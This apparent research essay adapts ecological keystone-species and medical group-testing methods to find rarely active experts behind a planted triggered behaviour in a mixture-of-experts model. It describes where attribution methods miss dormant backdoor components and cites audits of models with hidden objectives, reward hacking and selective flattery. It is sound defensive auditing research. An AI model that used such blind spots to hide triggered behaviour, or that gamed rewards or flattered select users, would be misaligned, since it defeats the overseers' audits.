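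Amit and Bashan (2023), in *Top-down identification of keystone taxa in the microbiome*, use survey data more directly. They divide samples into those with and without a species, then measure how much the rest of the community differs between the two groups. For a few leaf microbes, this measure correlated at 0.79 with the effects another team had found by experiment. But the measure can't distinguish a species that changes its community from one that merely thrives in certain kinds of community. Amit and Bashan also found groups of gut microbes that tended to occur together and all scored highly. They suggest that one or a few members of each group may be keystones and the rest "satellite species" that accompany them.

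Both methods will rank some species first even if the community has no keystone. To test how common keystones are, Pearl Mizrahi, Lee and colleagues (2025, *Structured interactions explain the absence of keystone species in synthetic microcosms*) grew 16 marine bacteria on each of eight food sources, leaving out one species at a time. In 115 of the 128 experiments, no other species appeared or disappeared as a result, and in 12, one did. The largest effect came from leaving out the dominant species on acetate, which let in two others.

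Theoretical work had suggested that keystones should be common, but the team found none. A standard population model reproduced this result when species vulnerable to one competitor tended to be vulnerable to others. But the figure of 115 partly reflects species that could not have mattered. On the sugar raffinose, for example, only five of the 16 species survived in the full community, and leaving out any of the other 11 changed nothing.

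### Attribution patching

Activation patching ablates a component by replacing its activation with the value from a reference prompt, such as the same sentence with a different name. Each component needs its own forward pass, so the number of passes can be very large. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

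Attribution patching estimates all these effects together:

estimated effect = (value on reference prompt − value on original prompt) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which a chosen score, such as the logit of the right answer, changes as the component's output changes. If a neuron outputs 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the reference prompt, and its gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is (1 − 3) × 0.2 = −0.4. One backward pass calculates every component's gradient, so each pair of prompts needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then checks the highest-ranked components by patching them individually. This corrects overestimates, but a component that the method badly underestimates may not rank high enough to be checked.

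If a component outputs zero on both prompts, the estimate is (0 − 0) × gradient = 0. This estimate is accurate, because actual patching would also have no effect. The estimate can be non-zero if one prompt contains the trigger, but a researcher looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have such a prompt.

Kramár and colleagues also identified two ways in which the method can miss active components. One is saturation, where the gradient is almost flat at the point of measurement. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and the first token's attention score is 10 higher than the second's. The first token receives 99.995 per cent of the attention, and a slight change in either score barely alters that. If patching makes the scores equal, the token's attention falls by 50 percentage points, but the straight-line estimate is a fall of 0.045 points, about 1,100 times too small. Calculating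 the new attention exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps fixes this, and takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a net effect of +0.10. If the method overestimates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, it gives a net effect of +0.01, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this error, the researchers ran one extra backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaged the absolute values of the results. A blocked layer can't contribute to the cancellation, so the component's score rises.

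They also proposed a check for important components that the ranking missed. After setting aside the highest-ranked components, the researcher patches random groups of the rest. If no group has much effect, the ranking probably didn't miss a component with a large effect. But the check covers only the prompts used, so it can't rule out a component that matters only in response to a trigger that those prompts lack.

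### Neuron circuits and communities

Arora and colleagues used a related method to find small circuits of neurons. Their score multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient. They calculate the gradient in a simplified version of the model, with the non-linear steps fixed at their values for the current prompt. This needs one backward pass, whereas the method they compared it with used ten. On a subject-verb agreement test, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly with the other neurons fixed at their averages.

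They also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked out 23 with clear descriptions. Some represented Dallas, some Texas, and some the instruction to name a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but not the capital of Texas. Because the method ranks neurons separately for each prompt, it could select a rarely active neuron that responds only to Texas, but someone would have to supply a prompt about Texas.

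*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes an attempt to avoid choosing the prompts by hand. The researchers, at Goodfire and Imperial College London, ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. For each prompt, they multiplied every neuron's activation by its gradient at the final token and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups they call communities.

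They then tested the groups on another ten million prompts. A group met both conditions of the test on a prompt if the prediction changed substantially when the group was removed, but not when the group was kept and almost all the other neurons in the same layers were removed. At least one group met both conditions on 10.3 per cent of prompts, compared with about 3 per cent when the researchers shuffled neurons between groups. One group of nine neurons controls whether the model predicts "is" or "are" after "there", and a pair of neurons suppresses the word "fraction".

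This method could find some rare behaviours. It requires two neurons to appear together at least five times, and a behaviour found in one prompt in a million would appear about ten times in ten million prompts. Rare neurons that always appear together would also stand out, because they would almost never do so by chance. But a behaviour found in one prompt in ten million would probably appear too few times. The limit is stricter still because the method examines only the final token, so a prompt counts only if it ends exactly where the neurons matter. The researchers acknowledge that frequent behaviours are easier to find and that their data may contain too few relevant prompts for others.

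### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities measure how a component would respond to a small shift in the training data. Researchers estimate them by making many small random changes to the component's weights, favouring changes that do little overall harm. They then compare each change's effect on the model's average loss with its effect on the prediction of one token. If the changes that raise average loss also tend to make that token less likely, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the component helps to predict the token. If they tend to make the token more likely, the susceptibility is positive, which suggests that the component suppresses it. A standard result in statistical physics links this relationship to how the component would respond if the token became slightly more common in the data.

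In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a model with 3 million parameters. They plotted tokens so that those with similar susceptibilities across the heads lay close together. Spaces and line breaks formed a separate cluster, the "spacing fin", which led the researchers to a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting spaces. The method can reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for, but it requires running many altered versions of the model, and this test used a tiny model.

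A dormant component would probably have a susceptibility of zero. If it is inactive on all the sampled text, small changes to its weights don't affect any prediction, and so don't affect the average loss, unless a change happens to activate it. Including a few prompts that activate it may not help much, because they would barely affect the average loss.

### Gradients and weights without activity

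A silent neuron can still have a non-zero gradient. The gradient estimates the effect of raising the neuron's output slightly above zero, so it approximates the stimulation in the ABS backdoor scanner with less computation. In the Goodfire team's experiment on one million prompts, groups chosen by activation times gradient explained 9.94 per cent of prompts, compared with 6.31 per cent for gradient alone and 2.72 per cent for activation alone. The gradient is therefore informative without the activation, although the experiment favoured neurons whose removal changed a prediction, and removing a silent neuron can't change one.

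Gradients alone can still miss a critical neuron. Suppose a neuron that is silent on ordinary text detects a trigger and passes a signal to a second neuron, which outputs zero until its input exceeds 5. On ordinary text the second neuron's input is well below 5, so raising the detector's output slightly doesn't switch the second neuron on. The gradient along that path is zero, even though a large signal from the detector would produce the behaviour.

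Researchers can examine a neuron's weights even if no input activates it. Its input weights determine what it responds to, and its output weights are the fixed pattern it adds to the running sum. By comparing that pattern with the numbers the model uses to score each token, a researcher can calculate which tokens the neuron would directly promote. If a neuron is inactive on all ordinary text but would strongly promote the name of an insecure function, it is worth investigating further.

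The size of a neuron's output weights is not a reliable measure of its importance on its own. If a neuron outputs either zero or a positive number, multiplying its input weights and threshold by ten and dividing its output weights by ten leaves its effect on the model unchanged, but the neuron would appear ten times weaker in a ranking by output weights. A fair measure has to combine the input and output weights. Even then, it doesn't show whether any real text could activate the neuron, or how later layers would respond.

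Evidence for ranking neurons by their weights is weak. In Ji and colleagues' control experiments, zeroing neurons with unusually large weights did much less harm than zeroing the same number of consistently active ones. In the Goodfire team's comparison, multiplying activation by the size of a neuron's output weights raised the share of prompts explained from 2.72 to only 2.74 per cent. But both tests concern behaviour that appears on ordinary text, so they don't show how well weights would reveal dormant neurons.

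Weights are more useful when researchers know what output to look for. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes how Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons involved in addition. They used arithmetic prompts to learn which internal patterns represent the answer, then selected neurons whose output weights matched those patterns. A similar method could work when researchers know the behaviour they are looking for but not what triggers it. For example, they could learn an output pattern from examples of code with security flaws, then look for inactive neurons that would produce it.

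Large weights on a neuron that appears inactive may also suggest that it has a function. Many training methods shrink every weight slightly at each step, and only neurons that some training example activates receive corrections that offset the shrinkage. If a neuron stopped responding to anything early in training, its weights should therefore shrink toward zero, while a neuron that responds to a rare phrase may keep large weights. This is a conjecture, and it would fail if training ended before unused weights had shrunk.

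The methods differ in cost and in how they treat a component that is silent on every tested input:

| Method | Main cost | Result for a silent component |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating components one at a time | One run per component per prompt | Zero |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts | Zero |
| Activation times gradient (neuron circuits) | One forward and one backward pass per prompt | Zero |
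| Neuron communities | The same for each of ten million prompts, plus removal tests | Absent from every group |
| Susceptibilities | Many runs with altered weights | Zero, unless a change switches it on |
| Gradient alone | One forward and one backward pass per prompt | Can be high |
| Weights alone | No runs | Can be high |

Only the last two methods can flag a dormant component, but they can just as easily flag one that no real input ever activates. The others can rank only components that the tested inputs activate, so using them to find a trigger-only component requires first finding an input that activates it.

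## How could a search for rarely active but critical components be run?

To test whether the ecologists' methods help, researchers need a model in which someone knows where the critical components are but the searchers do not. The search proposed here takes its parts from published work, but no published study seems to have combined them.

The test uses Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 experts across 48 layers. One team, the planters, trains the model to sign its answers with an invented name whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The behaviour is harmless, and a simple program can count how often it occurs. The other team, the searchers, knows the name but not the phrase or which experts the behaviour depends on.

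### Planting the behaviour in known experts

Ordinary training might spread a planted behaviour across the whole model, and then even the people who planted it would not know which components the search should find. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) show how to concentrate knowledge in chosen experts. They wanted developers to be able to delete hazardous knowledge before releasing a model. They added new experts to existing models and let text on the hazardous subject change only those experts. While the model trained on general text, they stopped the router from picking the new experts, so the model had to rely on the original ones. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed a general-knowledge score by less than 3.

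The planters could apply the same rule to three existing experts, using triggered prompts in place of the hazardous text. Adding new experts would reveal where to look, since a layer with 129 experts is easy to spot. The separation would not be perfect. Jin and colleagues found that some of the knowledge stayed in the original experts and in parts of the model that their training never changed. The planters should therefore remove each of the three experts in turn and check that the signature disappears each time.

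They should also use busy experts in some models and rarely used ones in others, so that the searchers can't guess which kind was used. Rarely used experts are a realistic choice, since *BadMoE* (2025) describes a backdoor that relies on experts a task seldom uses.

### Outcome and inputs

For every removal, the searchers need to measure both how often triggered prompts produce the signature and how well the model answers ordinary questions. A removal counts as positive only if the signature rate falls sharply and performance on ordinary questions stays about the same. If they measured only the signature rate, removing the super experts would look like a success, because the model could no longer write readable text, including the signature. The searchers can identify the three super experts by their output size, leave them in place during the main search and test them separately.

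Suppose the planters hide 100 triggered prompts among 10,000 others. The searchers run all the prompts through the intact model, pick out the 100 that produce the signature, and keep another 100 that are similar but don't produce it.

The 10,000 prompts should be of different kinds, because more text of the same kind may activate few new experts. When Aleksandrov and colleagues ran 500 online comments through a later release of this model, an average of 7.8 experts per layer went unused. Adding a long written instruction made each input 14 times as long but still left 7.6 unused, presumably because the instruction was the same every time. Adding 100 learned vectors, which are unlike ordinary text, cut the number to 3.0.

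### Removing experts in groups

Testing components one at a time is practical when there are few of them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes a study that did this for all 144 attention heads of BERT, an early language model. But testing 6,144 experts this way on 200 prompts would require about 1.2 million answers.

Medicine has a cheaper method. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from many soldiers and testing the mixture for syphilis. A negative result cleared everyone in the group at once. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, survey the mathematics that grew out of this idea. If no group may contain more than g items, and k of the n items are the ones sought, the number of tests is roughly

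tests = n/g + k × log₂ g

The first term counts the removals needed to test every group once, and the second counts those needed to split the positive groups. With groups of 64, the searchers first make 6,144 / 64 = 96 removals. When a group is positive, they restore all its experts and then remove only 32 of them. If the signature disappears again, the critical expert is among those 32. Otherwise, it is among the other 32. Six halvings reduce 64 experts to one. Finding three critical experts in three different groups therefore takes 96 + (3 × 6) = 114 removals, instead of the 6,144 needed to test each expert separately.

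If the searchers form the groups at random, three critical experts will all be in different groups about 97 per cent of the time. After finding one critical expert in a group, the searchers can check for a second by removing the other 63 experts together. This takes one extra removal per positive group.

Larger groups would be cheaper still:

| Experts per group | First-round removals | Total for three critical experts | Share of the model removed at once |
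|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 384 | 396 | 0.3% |
| 64 | 96 | 114 | 1% |
| 256 | 24 | 48 | 4% |
| 1,024 | 6 | 36 | 17% |

No method could guarantee finding three critical experts among 6,144 with fewer than 36 removals, because there are about 38.6 billion possible sets of three and 35 yes-or-no results can distinguish only about 34.4 billion. But removing enough noncritical experts together can also stop a model from working, whereas healthy blood doesn't make a mixed sample test positive.

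How many experts a model can lose depends on which layers they are in. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed active experts from OLMoE, a small open model that uses eight experts per token in each layer. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven of the eight raised the average loss by less than 0.083. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155. The search should therefore spread each group of removed experts over many layers. If a group of 64 experts is spread evenly over 48 layers, no layer loses more than two.

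The halvings must be done in sequence, so the 114 removals take seven rounds. Dorfman's original method tests every member of a positive group individually, which would take 96 + (3 × 64) = 288 removals but only two rounds. Searchers with many computers might prefer it, because they could run the removals in each round at the same time.

### Starting with the silent experts

The search so far hasn't used information about the experts' activity. If 7.8 experts per layer are silent on ordinary text, the model has about 374 silent experts. Removing all of them at once can't harm the model on that text, so the search can begin by doing this and checking whether the signature still appears on triggered prompts.

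If the signature disappears, they divide the 374 silent experts into six groups and continue as before. If all three critical experts are silent, the search takes 1 + 6 + 18 = 25 removals. If the signature survives, they set the silent experts aside and divide the remaining 5,770 into 91 groups, which takes 1 + 91 + 18 = 110 removals. If only some of the critical experts are silent, the total is 116. Starting with the silent experts therefore adds at most two removals and can save 89.

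Removing all the silent experts first also helps when two of them share a role that either could fill alone, because it takes out both.

A search can use activity to decide which components to test first, but not to predict which ones are important. Engmann and colleagues tested four measures of activity at five layers in each of three models. For each of the 60 combinations, they took 200 tokens and, at each token, separately removed the most and least active of the experts in use, by that measure. No measure reliably predicted which removal would do more damage at any layer of any model. They tested only experts in use on Wikipedia text, so their results don't show whether an expert's inactivity helps predict its importance.

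### From single predictions to whole answers

The first round can be quick because it takes one pass per prompt. The searchers give the model one of its own recorded answers, cut off where the signature began, and measure how likely the name is to come next. They then repeat each removal that gave a positive result while the model writes whole answers, and do the same for every halving.

This shortcut could miss an expert that affects the signature only by changing the text before it, because the recorded answer supplies that text. Generating whole answers for all 96 groups would avoid this risk, but would take 19,200 answers for 200 prompts. The full set of 114 removals would take 22,800 answers, less than 2 per cent of the number needed to test every expert alone.

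If the model always picks its most likely next token, as it did in Aleksandrov and colleagues' tests, random token choice can't explain a difference between two runs. Researchers should check for several kinds of failure. In one version of Qwen with three quarters of its experts removed, only 0.2 per cent of answers were unreadable, but about 29 per cent of a sample of answers repeated a phrase until they reached the length limit.

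The method of removal also matters. Aleksandrov and colleagues removed experts in two ways. One stops the router from selecting an expert, so the next-ranked expert runs instead, much as another species may move into a vacated space. The other lets the expert run but sets its output to zero. If the signature remains after the first kind of removal but not the second, the replacement expert may be acting as a backup.

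### Confirming the suspects

Halving can wrongly identify an expert as critical. Suppose a group tests positive by mistake. The searchers remove half of it, see no effect, and conclude that the critical expert must be in the other half. After six such steps, they have identified an expert without ever seeing its removal have any effect. They should therefore check each expert they identify by removing it alone.

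They should then remove the suspect's whole group again but spare the suspect, as in the rescue control on Qwen's super experts. If the suspect is the only critical expert in the group, the signature should return. Finally, they can take 20 control experts from the same layer with similar levels of use and remove them one at a time. If the suspect were no different from the controls, removing it would have the largest effect of the 21 removals about 5 per cent of the time.

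These checks take 22 removals per suspect, so checking three suspects takes 66 and brings the total to 180. In the first round, testing 96 groups at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold would produce about five positive results by chance. Engmann and colleagues divided the threshold by the number of comparisons and also required two different statistical tests to agree. Dividing by 96 would lower the threshold to about 0.05 per cent.

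### When two experts share a role

If the planters had trained two experts so that either could produce the signature, a group would test positive only if it contained both. *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (2026) calls this complex group testing, in which a test is positive only if it includes every member of some hidden set.

With random groups of 64, the two experts are in the same group about 1 per cent of the time, so the 96 removals would almost always miss them. Checking every pair with groups of this size would take at least 9,361 removals, which is more than testing every expert alone would take.

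Larger groups again reduce the number of removals. The searchers could divide the model into 12 blocks of 512 experts and remove two blocks at a time. The 66 possible pairs of blocks cover every pair of experts. If the critical pair is in different blocks, the searchers can find the first expert by halving one block nine times while the other stays removed, then find the second with nine more halvings. The total is 84 removals, but each of the first 66 takes out a sixth of the model. *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016) proves a bound which implies that, in theory, about 25 tests are enough to find one hidden pair if groups can be any size.

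For larger sets, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes shortcuts such as grouping neurons with correlated activity before removing them.

Ecologists also remove whole functional types, such as all the grasses. Díaz and colleagues report that losing an entire type tends to have strong effects, and that in one grassland, which type was lost mattered more than how many species were lost. The searchers could form a functional group without extra removals by using recordings they already have to compare how often the router picks each expert on triggered prompts and on matched prompts without the trigger. Jin and colleagues used a similar difference to choose which experts to copy, because frequency on the hazardous text alone tended to select experts that are used often on all text. If the searchers group the 64 experts with the largest differences, a single removal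 may remove both members of the pair.

Partial compensation is easier to handle. If removing a suspected expert cuts the signature rate only from 98 to 60 per cent, the searchers can keep that expert out and search again for its backups. This takes another 96 removals, plus six for each backup they find.

The search could miss a critical expert if removing another expert in the same group undoes the damage. Aldridge and colleagues describe a similar problem in tests where some items are inhibitors, which turn a positive result negative. A particular inhibitor has about a 1 per cent chance of being in the same random group as the critical expert. Repeating the first round with new random groups takes another 96 removals and reduces the chance that the inhibitor masks the critical expert both times to about one in 10,000.

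### When the trigger is missing

None of these remedies helps if the 10,000 prompts don't contain the trigger. The planters should include some trials of this kind.

One remedy is to force the router to pick the silent experts. Testing each of the 374 experts at five output strengths takes 1,870 runs. But a forced expert still receives information about an ordinary token, and it may produce the behaviour only when it receives what earlier layers compute from the trigger. On the model described above, the searchers would also have to switch on all three planted experts together, and there are about 8.6 million ways to choose three experts from 374. Forcing all 374 at once would take only one run, but it would probably ruin the model's answer.

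Better inputs may be more promising. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained models that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. This resembles a trigger, since the behaviour depends on who the user claims to be. An AI agent rarely discovered the behaviour through ordinary conversation, and tools that examined the models' internal activity didn't help. When the agent had a tool that made the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated them. The searchers could generate prompts the same way and then look for the signature in the answers.

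### What blind searches have found

*AuditBench* is the largest of several recent exercises in which investigators look for planted behaviours without knowing what they are. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so in *AuditBench* Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents, which investigated each of 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

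Conversation alone succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Features from sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the features pointed to the formats of programming problems, but the agents did not work out what the model was doing. A tool can therefore produce relevant evidence without improving the investigators' conclusions, so the searchers' score should depend on the experts they finally name.

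How the planters train a model also affects the result. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest training method and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, so planters who used only one method might make a search look much better or worse than it is. *AuditBench* also tests only whether agents can name a behaviour, not whether they can find the components behind it.

### Scoring the search

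Each team of searchers should submit a final list of experts before the planters reveal the answer. The main score is the fraction of the planted experts that the team listed. False alarms need a separate score, because a team could find every planted expert by listing all 6,144 experts. Some models should have no planted behaviour, so that any expert a team lists for them is a false alarm.

A search that flags an expert the planters didn't choose isn't necessarily wrong, because that expert may carry the signal from one planted expert to another. If removing it alone stops the signature, leaves ordinary answers intact and has a far larger effect than removing the matched controls, the planters should report it separately.

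The search should also compete against simpler methods with the same budget. With 114 removals:

- Testing experts at random, one at a time, would find 1.9 per cent of the planted experts on average, and at least one of three about 5.5 per cent of the time.
- Testing the least active experts one at a time would find about 30 per cent if all the planted experts were among the 374 silent ones, and none if they were all busy.
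- Testing experts in order of how much more often they run when the trigger is present could do much better, provided the inputs contain the trigger.
- Group testing with random groups should find all three if each is necessary and they are in different groups.

The last comparison matters most because group testing comes from medicine, not ecology. The ecological additions are to start with the silent experts, group experts by function, search again after a removal, and use matched controls. In models with three experts that are each necessary on their own, these additions can reduce the number of removals needed and the number of false alarms, but they can find few if any more experts. They should find more in models where experts share a role.

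If the full design and random groups use the same number of removals on those models, and the full design finds no more planted experts and produces as many false alarms, the ecological steps add nothing. If ranking experts by how much more often they run when the trigger is present works as well as either method, group removals are also unnecessary for finding candidates. Confirming a candidate would still require removing it.

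A small trial could easily miss a real benefit. Suppose the teams compare the two designs on 20 models with shared roles. If the designs were equally good and there were no ties, the full design would win on 15 or more models only about 2 per cent of the time, so that result would be good evidence in its favour. But even if the full design were better on 70 per cent of all such models, it would reach 15 wins in only about 42 per cent of trials. A tie between the designs would therefore count against the ecological steps only if the trial included many more models.

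The searchers should also develop their methods on different models from the ones used for scoring. Lindsay warns that researchers who know the correct answer may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge led them to it. Choosing the group size or the threshold after seeing where the planters put the experts would have the same effect.
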